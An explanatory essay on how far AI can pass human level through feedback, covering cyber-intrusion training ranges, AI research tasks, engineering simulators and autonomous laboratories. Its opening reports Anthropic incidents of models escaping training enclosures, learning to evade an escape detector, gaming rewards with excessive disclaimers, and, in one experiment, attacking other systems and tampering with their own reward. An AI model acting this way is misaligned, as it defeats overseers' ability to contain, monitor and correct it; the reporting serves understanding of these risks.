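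The $85 for an attempt on a range thus doesn't account for the risk that a model escapes. Training uses so many attempts that even a rare escape becomes likely. If a model escapes in one attempt in 100,000, a million attempts will produce about ten escapes. Anthropic adds that intrusion exercises favour models that persist and look for ways around obstacles, which makes escapes more likely than in other kinds of training.

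Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to break out under close supervision. Testers should also check that the task is solvable, because models often look for workarounds when it isn't. For its own training, Anthropic built a program that detects escape attempts. It had to adapt the program so that models wouldn't learn to evade it, because training that punishes only the attempts the program detects will favour those it misses.

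Faulty practice tasks caused delays even before the incidents. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. For example, it added excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring, the company was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

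To see what such faults can cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its enclosure, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic reported all these findings itself, and when it published them, it was still planning an independent review of the incidents.

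A careful developer's progress in intrusion depends partly on how quickly it can build enclosures and tasks that it trusts. A reckless developer could skip much of this work and train faster, but would risk unintended attacks and a model that had learned to cheat.

### AI research tasks with a quick score

Some parts of AI research suit learning by practice as well as any game does. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up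 of 4 times.

Anthropic calls this result superhuman, but the comparison is with a skilled person who works for a day, and the best engineers might get much further in a month. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. Code that engineers have tuned for years has much less waste to remove.

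Others have obtained similar results on such tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which AI agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line.

Anthropic also tried a harder problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success by how far researchers closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the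 scoring rules. These figures are also self-reported.

The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. Quick scores in AI research generally have this problem. Experiments on small models give fast feedback, but developers mostly want to know what will work on large models, and they can be sure only after training one. If each training run took two months, 1,000 successive rounds of learning from the results would take 167 years.

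### Research questions that need a judge

Many research tasks can't be scored until someone judges whether the result was worth having. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two such tasks, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The first task was to find out how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second was to develop a way to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

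For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed each paper as they would a conference submission and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who gave a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

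Their judgement was much worse. The agents began with hypotheses close to those of the human authors but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

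AI reviewers might provide the missing feedback. The agents sent their drafts to several, including a copy of the same model that saw only the finished paper. Across 15 rounds of revision, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of this kind could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The agents also responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats, and a system trained to satisfy these reviewers might just learn to write better caveats.

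Human reviewers also give a noisy signal. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The original authors are better judges, but each review takes them days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers.

Two papers are too few to support a general conclusion. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will surpass people at relatively few tasks, are among the authors. Still, the reviewers' complaints were specific and the scores were far apart. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol also produced nearly all the same failures.

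Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, then showed various models only the session up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion was judged better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

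This self-reported result is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a mistake. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The judge also knew the outcome of the person's choice but could only guess the outcome of the model's suggestion, because no one had tried it.

### From faster work to faster progress

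Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, and that a typical engineer now adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company concedes that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic suspects is also too high.

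Anthropic's measures of overall progress show more modest gains. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and described the model as "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. In July, it had also found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

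These findings are also self-reported, and the outside check on them was limited. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had ten working days to test Opus 5.5 on five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. The system card describes the outside testing as consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic has commercial reasons to advertise fast progress but also reasons to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

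Engineers can produce several times as much code without doubling the pace of research, because code is only part of the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the relationship. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Even if engineers really wrote code eight times faster, research would be less than twice as fast if coding had been less than 57% of the work. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

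### Does computing power limit AI research?

If AI took over all the human work in AI research, progress would still have to wait for experiments. Testing an idea about AI usually means training or running a model, which takes chips and electricity. A developer can start a million more copies of an AI researcher, but the copies need chips to run on and then compete for the remaining chips to test their ideas. Anthropic expects that once AI could build its own successors, the pace of progress would depend on the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods. It thinks chip production or electricity supply could hold back progress before then, but considers this unlikely.

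Suppose a research project spends 60% of its time on thinking and programming and 40% on waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, making the first part 50 times faster makes the project only 2.4 times faster. Even if the first part took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

One reply is that AI research can reduce its own need for computing. If AI also halved the time each experiment takes, the same project would become 4.7 times faster. Anthropic's training-code task measures this type of improvement, and it is the part of AI research where practice works best. But the savings get harder to find as the code improves, and developers may use them for larger models instead of quicker experiments.

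Researchers can also test ideas on small models, which need far less computing power. That works when the results carry over to large models, but they may not, as the agents' method for supervising a stronger model shows.

A third reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments because it chooses them well. That is plausible, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were worst at choosing experiments. They used much of their available computing time on tests too weak to settle anything, so more chips would have helped them little.

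Anthropic's broadest reply is that good judgement matters less than people think. The company argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which it says AI already does well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores. The more it depends on improving scores, the more of the field AI can learn by practice, and the more progress will depend on computing power.

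A shortage of computing power makes each attempt slower and more expensive, but it doesn't make the feedback wrong. More chips let more experiments run at once, but a large training run still has to finish before anyone can learn from it.

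## Simulators in engineering

Engineers can build a new engine or aircraft to find out whether it works, but this is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. They can also test it in a simulator, a program that models the world and computes the consequences of an action. A simulator gives an AI much of what made self-play work in games, including quick attempts, a fresh start after each failure and crashes that do no damage. But a simulator only approximates how a real drone behaves, whereas a program can reproduce the game of Go exactly.

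### The reality gap

The reality gap is the loss of performance when something learned in a simulator is used in the world. (Robotics researchers often use the term for the differences that cause the loss. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the loss itself the performance gap.) If $J$ is the average total reward that a controller earns, the gap is:

$$G = |J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}|$$

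The differences come from what simulators leave out or simplify. Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens of examples. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend. They rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load and with age, so a real motor may be weaker than the simulated one, especially when the load is heavy.

A simulator can be useful for learning without being exact. It mainly has to rank controllers correctly, so that one that does better in the simulator also does better in the real world. Researchers can check this by testing several controllers in both and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is near zero, improvement in the simulator is little evidence of improvement in the real world, however realistic the simulator looks.

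Most engineering simulators calculate what happens from the laws of physics. A world model is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings by predicting what follows each action. It can cover processes for which nobody has good equations, but it is reliable only near the data it learned from. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an error bound with two parts, one for the model's inaccuracy and one for how far the behaviour under test differs from the recorded behaviour. The second part is a particular problem for passing human level when the recordings show people at work, because a system that finds better methods moves away from the data that made its world model accurate.

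A common remedy for the reality gap is domain randomisation. Engineers can't measure a drone's drag or motor strength exactly, so they train the controller in thousands of versions of the simulator, each with different values. This keeps the controller from relying on the quirks of any one version, and if it works in all of them, it will probably work on the real drone too. However, a controller that has to work for every possible drone may be too cautious for the actual one. Randomisation also varies only what the simulator contains, so varying the drone's weight won't prepare the controller for turbulence from other drones if the simulator leaves that out.

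### How small errors grow

Suppose that at each step a simulator puts at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability on the wrong outcomes, and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. After $t$ steps, the chance that the simulation has gone astray is at most $t\varepsilon$. Adding this up over $H$ steps limits the error in the total reward:

$$|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}| \le \varepsilon\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}$$

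With a per-step simulator error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the estimate can be off by about 5% of the maximum reward over 100 steps and about 50% over 1,000 steps.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the lemma overcounts errors, because a simulation that has already diverged from reality can't diverge again. Their exact limit on the error is 4.8% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. They also construct an example that reaches this limit, so any better guarantee requires knowing more about the problem.

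Simulation errors are a bigger problem in long tasks with a single score at the end. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a limit of $H\varepsilon$ for the error from simulating such a task, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error per step. With an error of 0.1% per step, the total could reach 10% of the maximum score over 100 steps, and over 1,000 steps the limit guarantees nothing. The paper also proposes a model that predicts the final score directly, without simulating the steps in between. The limit on this model's error doesn't grow with the length of the task, but training it still requires enough real scores.

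These are worst cases, and in practice errors often cancel. A controller that measures its position hundreds of times a second can also correct small deviations before they grow, but deviations can build up in a plan that has to run for months without correction.

As with reward models, optimisation favours designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good and the simulator misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The design with the highest simulated score will look about 16% better than it is.

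Reinforcement learning can also exploit errors that aren't random. For example, a simulated robot may learn to move by exploiting a fault in how the program handles collisions. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in a simulator can fall short of the best one in the world by up to twice the error in the estimates, because the simulator may underestimate the policy that is best in the world and overestimate the one that training chose. In the example with 1,000 steps, the possible shortfall is almost three-quarters of the maximum reward.

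### Drones that raced against champions

In drone racing, pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steer through a series of gates. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, the first AI to beat human champions at the sport, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Swift learned to fly in a simulator, which the researchers corrected with data from real flights. It won 15 of 25 races against three champions. But the races took place on the researchers' own indoor track, where they could collect those data with a motion-tracking system.

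*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a drone that won under harder conditions at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, each with one camera and a motion sensor, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the track. The winning team, from Delft University of Technology, used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small neural network that sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Separate software used the camera images to work out where the drone was.

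The most reliable controller trained in simulation with most of the drone's properties varied by 50%, and it completed 38 of 43 real flights. The fastest controller trained with narrower variation in several properties and finished two laps in 16.56 seconds. Its rewards also differed, so the narrower variation may not explain its speed. On its fastest run, it kept the drone under control even though the forces on the drone sometimes differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%.

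The drone knocked out three human world champions in a row. The published results list no finishing times for the champions in those races or for either drone in the final, so crashes apparently decided much of the contest. But the Delft drone was also clearly faster, finishing its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while no human pilot finished in under 19 seconds in the semi-finals or the race for third place.

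The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it didn't model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. Practice in the simulator couldn't solve this problem. The camera sat on a flexible mount that shifted after impacts and repairs, so the team flew the real drone around the track with a cautious controller and used the recorded images to correct for the camera's new angle.

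A human won the next championship, in January 2026. *ITWeb's A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organiser, reports that a drone from TII Racing, a team in Abu Dhabi, flew the fastest lap of anyone, at 12.032 seconds. It then lost a best-of-nine final to the human champion MinChan Kim. According to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, the score was 4–4 when the AI drone hit a gate and failed to recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that her drone, unlike human pilots, can't recover from a collision. She added that unfamiliar lighting can affect its camera, and that turbulence from another drone can disturb its sensors and make it lose control.

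AI drones trained in simulators can now fly a lap faster than human champions, but they are not yet reliably better racers, and nine races are too few to settle which is better. Most of the remaining causes of their losses, such as collisions, odd lighting and another drone's wake, are hard to simulate. In a race between four AI drones at the same event, two hit gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course.

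### Plasma and fighter aircraft

A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from its walls. The magnets need constant adjustment, and a mistake can end the experiment in milliseconds. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes a neural network trained in a physics simulator to control all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. The network then controlled the real tokamak without further training, adjusting the coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several configurations, including two separate plasmas at once.

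The researchers varied the plasma properties that they couldn't measure well, and ended a training attempt whenever the plasma entered conditions where they distrusted the simulator. The network therefore learned to stay where the physics was well understood. Excluding conditions in this way is a good defence against a system exploiting a simulator's errors, but it also stops the system from discovering anything useful in those conditions.

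Some plasma behaviour is too complicated to simulate quickly from equations. One example is an instability that tears the plasma's magnetic structure. To control it, Seo, Kim and colleagues trained a world model on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that a controller trained against this model kept the risk of tearing low on the real machine. The method depended on an archive of experiments that a new type of reactor wouldn't have.

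No person can steer a plasma by hand, so these controllers have to be compared with ones that engineers designed. The results show that controllers trained in a simulator can work on a real reactor, but not that they are much better than the best ones engineers have designed.

In a 2020 air combat contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, an AI from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The AI received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to find with sensors. It also often made head-on gun attacks at close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

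DARPA then put AI pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. It reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and one flown by a person. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. In 2025, Saab and Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter under AI control in practice fights at longer range, also with a safety pilot.

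DARPA didn't publish who won, so the flights show that AI can fly dogfights safely, but not that it is better than the best pilots. The programme also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. That is much faster than an ordinary flight-test programme, but it suggests that the developers still had a lot to learn from flying the real aircraft. Dogfights are also easier to simulate than wars, because they last minutes and depend mostly on aerodynamics that engineers know well, while simulating a war requires assumptions about what thousands of people will do.

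### Designing rockets and chips

Unlike a controller, a design can't adjust to correct mistakes once it is built. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) connected language models to a flight simulator for high-powered amateur rockets and had them design rockets to reach a given altitude or land at a given point. Leading models of the time knew a lot about rocketry but made poor use of the simulator's results, and stopped improving below the level of human experts. After reinforcement learning with the simulator, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters outperformed both the larger models and the human experts.

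This is close to what happened with games and proofs, but the rockets flew only in the simulator. How much that matters depends on the task. Altitude depends mostly on thrust, weight and drag, which engineers can measure, but the landing point depends on the wind. A rocket that descends from 1,000 metres at five metres a second is in the air for 200 seconds, so an error of one metre a second in the simulated wind moves the landing point by 200 metres. A model that learns to land within a few metres in the simulator has partly learned to fit the simulated wind.

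Chip layout is the best-known and most disputed design case. A modern chip contains large blocks, such as memory, that designers must place so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning to place the blocks one at a time. It reports that the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours. Google later named the system AlphaChip and says it has used the layouts in several generations of its AI chips.

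*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) independently tested the method. In its tests, older methods, including a commercial tool and simulated annealing (a search that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones), generally did as well or better. Igor Markov, a chip designer who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, argued in several papers that the original comparison was unsound.

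Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run the method properly. The test left out pre-training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, and stopped before training had finished. Cheng and colleagues had said that Google hadn't released its pre-training data.

Given the reply, the independent test is weak evidence against the full system, since a method that learns from experience should do worse with less of it. But the reply isn't evidence for the system either. Google's use of the layouts in real chips shows that they are good enough to manufacture, and Google has little reason to use layouts it knows are worse. Only an open comparison on the same modern chips, with equal computing for each method, could show that the layouts are better than anything a human expert with good tools can produce.

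The dispute is mostly about baselines and computing, not the accuracy of the simulators. Chip designers have accurate programs for checking timing and power, and trust them enough to spend many millions of dollars on manufacture. But a full check takes hours or longer, so AlphaChip trained on a quick estimate based mainly on wire length and crowding. Cheng and colleagues found that this estimate correlated poorly with the final measurements. So even an excellent simulator may be too slow to train against, and the faster substitute reintroduces the reliability problem.

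### Why self-driving took so long

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts AlphaZero's hours of training with more than two decades for self-driving cars, and attributes the delay to the danger of mistakes on real roads. *Second Thoughts' Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, adds that every stage of development at Waymo, Google's sister company, needed painstaking field trials. On one occasion, a group of Waymo cars gathered in a parking lot at night and honked at each other, which nobody had thought to simulate.

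Newer work suggests that learning to drive is no longer the slow part of developing a self-driving car. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., Apple, 2025) trained simulated drivers entirely against copies of themselves, with no human driving data. The simulator produced 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors, and the drivers covered 1.6 billion kilometres. The resulting policy set records on three standard tests and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

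The driving policy trained by self-play did well even in recorded scenes with human drivers, although self-play could have taught it conventions that people don't share. The road layout and the variety of driving styles in training probably ruled out many such conventions. But the policy solved the part of driving that most resembles a game, since it received the positions of other vehicles directly instead of having to find them in camera images, and it never drove a real car.

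Developers are trying to simulate the rest. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model that generates artificial camera and laser-sensor data for events its cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado. This could make practice on such events much cheaper, but the simulations are hard to check against reality because the real events are rare.

The slowest part is establishing that a self-driving car is safe. Road accidents kill about 1.1 Americans per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. More computing can't reduce that number, because a simulator can't provide evidence for its own accuracy.

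Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Earlier that year, *Second Thoughts* had named freeways as one of Waymo's limits, but Waymo began offering freeway rides in November. The crash comparison is with average drivers, including tired and drunk ones, so it doesn't show that the cars drive better than the best humans.

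Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast is therefore right about product development but misleading about learning. A driving policy can now learn under almost the same conditions as AlphaZero. Developers spent decades on perception, rare events and evidence of safety, and a less cautious developer could have saved some of that time by accepting more deaths.

### Manufacture, wear and unknown physics

Simulators are most accurate where engineers know the equations, can measure the important properties and have checked the predictions against real machines in the same conditions. Circuit timing, ordinary flight and the magnetic control of plasma meet these requirements reasonably well. In such fields, AI could surpass the best human engineers by practising in a simulator, as long as the simulator is fast enough to train on.

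Designs often fail because of manufacturing, even when the simulator's physics is sound. Aljalbout and colleagues note that robot simulators rarely include manufacturing tolerances, the small differences between parts that should be identical. Optimised designs are more vulnerable to these differences than ordinary ones, because optimisation removes any strength that isn't needed in the simulation. If a design works only when a wall is exactly two millimetres thick, many copies will fail when the factory produces walls between 1.9 and 2.1 millimetres. Designers can randomise the thickness during training, but they have to know how much it varies, and for a new manufacturing process nobody knows that until the factory runs.

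Wear makes feedback slow again, because materials crack, joints loosen and batteries lose capacity over years of use. Engineers speed up the tests with extra heat or load, but then they have to assume that fast wear resembles slow wear. A simulator can't predict how a new alloy will age, because its predictions for familiar alloys depend on observations of how they aged.

In other cases, such as combustion inside a rocket engine, the physics itself is unknown or too complicated to calculate. In the 1960s, engineers needed about 2,000 full-scale tests to stop violent pressure swings in the combustion chamber of the F-1, the engine that powered the Saturn V moon rocket. Modern simulators would help a great deal, but turbulence is chaotic, so tiny errors still grow quickly. The same difficulty affects friction and contact, which is one reason robots' hands have improved more slowly than their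 legs.

A simulator can also be excellent for existing designs but unreliable for new ones. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons since 1992 without explosive tests, relying partly on simulations checked against data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. Those data are much less useful for checking simulations of a weapon that works differently. An AI that tries to surpass human engineering will often explore designs outside the range people have tested, where its simulator is least reliable.

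Real tests can correct a simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend finishing by trying the result in the world, correcting the simulator and training again. *Where is the world rich in feedback?* makes a similar point about medicine, where a very good biology simulator probably wouldn't replace clinical trials but might greatly reduce how many fail. The important latency is then the time each round of real tests takes. If a new engine needs ten rounds of correction, the work takes ten months when each round takes a month to build and fire, but 20 years when each round has to wait two years for parts to wear out.

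## AI-run experiments in natural science

Engineers can use real tests to correct a simulator, but in much of biology, chemistry and materials science, nobody knows the equations well enough to write a good one, so most of the feedback has to come from experiments. In some laboratories, AI now chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

### How an autonomous laboratory works

An autonomous laboratory repeats four steps:

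1. **Propose.** Software chooses a batch of experiments, such as which chemicals to mix and how much of each.
2. **Run.** Robots measure out the liquids or powders and move the samples between machines.
3. **Measure.** Instruments record what happened, such as how much of a product formed.
4. **Update.** The results change what the software proposes next. A language model can simply read them, or developers can use them to adjust the model through reinforcement learning.

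*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this loop with mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution using almost no resources. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and resolves only part of the question.

AI can greatly speed up proposing experiments and analysing results, and robots can work through the night, but neither can make cells grow faster or diseases progress faster. Suppose researchers need a week to plan an experiment and a culture needs a day to grow. If AI cuts the planning time to almost nothing, each round of planning and testing takes about one day instead of eight. If the experiment takes two years, the same saving shortens the round by about 1%.

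Running an experiment can already be very convenient. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a demonstration that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave in Boston in February 2026. Conference visitors suggested experiments in plain language, and by that afternoon the company's robots were running dozens at once. But a language model is only a small part of such a laboratory. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that autonomous laboratories existed before language models controlled them, and that they still need the same robotics, databases and engineering.

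### Six rounds of protein synthesis

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Researchers break open bacteria, extract the machinery that builds proteins, and mix it with DNA and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to work out by reasoning alone.

OpenAI and Ginkgo searched for a cheaper recipe for making a protein (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with room to test 78 recipes four times each. The protein they chose glows, so an instrument could score each well by its brightness.

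| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract, web access, data tools, and a paper on the best existing recipe |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results of the fourth round |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide, written by experts, for choosing among designs |

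(These recipes add up to 28,008, although the paper gives a total of 29,527 for the six rounds and about 36,000 for the whole project.)

After six months, the best recipe made a gram of protein for $422, compared with $698 for the previous record. It also made 27% more protein per litre. The $698 figure comes from another laboratory's published results, because Smith and colleagues didn't test the old recipe alongside their own.

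It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from feedback. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after people had improved the DNA and the cell extract and had given GPT-5 the paper on the existing record. No version of the experiment gave GPT-5 all of this help but withheld the earlier results. GPT-5 did contribute good ideas, including several ingredients that the record recipe relied on, which it suggested before it saw the paper.

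People also did more of the work than one might expect from the word "autonomous". They wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the cell extract, loaded the machines and repeated the best recipes by hand in larger tubes. In the first round, four copies of the same recipe often differed by more than 40%. People reduced the typical variation to 17% by diluting some stock solutions and replacing others so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. The number of repeats needed for a given precision grows with the square of the variation, so this improved precision about as much as running 5.5 times as many wells would have.

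The quick measurement in small wells wasn't a very good guide to the slower one in tubes. Of the six top recipes in the paper, the cheapest one in tubes produced the least protein in the wells, 0.29 grams per litre compared with 3.04 in a tube. Another recipe produced 0.78 in a well but only 2.77 in a tube. Some of these figures have large errors, but the mismatch could plausibly arise because the mixture gets less oxygen in a small well. A laboratory that optimised only for the wells could therefore miss the best recipe for tubes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also notes that the improvement applies to a single protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, only nine appeared in detectable amounts.

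Reaction time caused little of the delay. Each batch usually needed 20 hours to react, so six rounds required only about five days of reaction time out of the six months. With more machines and better preparation, this work could go much faster before reaction time became the limit.

### One chemical idea, 10,080 reactions

A second OpenAI project started with a much more open question. *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5.4 to an automated laboratory run by Molecule.one and asked it to improve one of several important types of reaction. The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists picked four of the highest-ranked ones to test.

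One proposal concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which joins carbon to nitrogen and often gives little product with a family of molecules common in medicines. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO. The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two cycles, and the average yield (the share of the possible product that formed) rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated 14 reactions by hand at a larger scale and got a higher yield in 11. The project took three months. People chose the proposals, prepared materials and corrected the plans. For example, they ruled out a solvent that they feared would react with some of the oxidants.

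Four outside chemists thought the result new and worth publishing, but it provides little evidence about learning from feedback, because the main idea came before the first experiment and there were only two cycles. The second cycle found that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO works nearly as well, a useful but small step. The thousands of reactions mostly showed that the idea worked across many molecules.

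AI can also produce ideas much faster than a laboratory can test them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. The researchers chose to test hypotheses about five of the amino acids, and people still did some of the physical work.

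### What A-Lab made

A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and heating them in a furnace. It then directs X-rays at the product. The X-rays scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged, and software uses this pattern to identify the compounds that formed.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) claimed that A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, running about 21 experiments a day. Most of the 41 came from recipes proposed by software that had learned from published ones, and only six required the laboratory to learn from its own failures.

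Critics then re-examined the evidence and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, Chemistry World reported. They argued that the software had analysed the X-ray patterns badly, and that many of the compounds were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. According to VentureBeat, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better but maintained that the laboratory had made compounds with the right ingredients.

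In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and checked the other 40 by hand. The software had been right about 36, and the X-ray data were inconclusive for the other four.

A-Lab could make most of its target materials, but its claim to have discovered new ones didn't hold up. If a system that learns from its own results rewards samples it has misread, training will favour recipes whose products are easy to misread. Instruments also can't measure whether a material is new to science, so someone has to compare it with everything chemists have already made.

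### Training on laboratory results

GPT-5 learned from Ginkgo's experiments by reading the results. Some researchers instead use laboratory results, usually existing ones, as the reward in reinforcement learning.

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter language model that practised on 577,790 chemistry tasks built from experimental data. It outperformed earlier general-purpose chemistry models. *SynReason* describes a model that suggests ingredients for making a material and earns a reward for matching a recipe from a real experiment. This reward is close to imitation, because the model gets no credit for a recipe that would work but that no chemist has tried.

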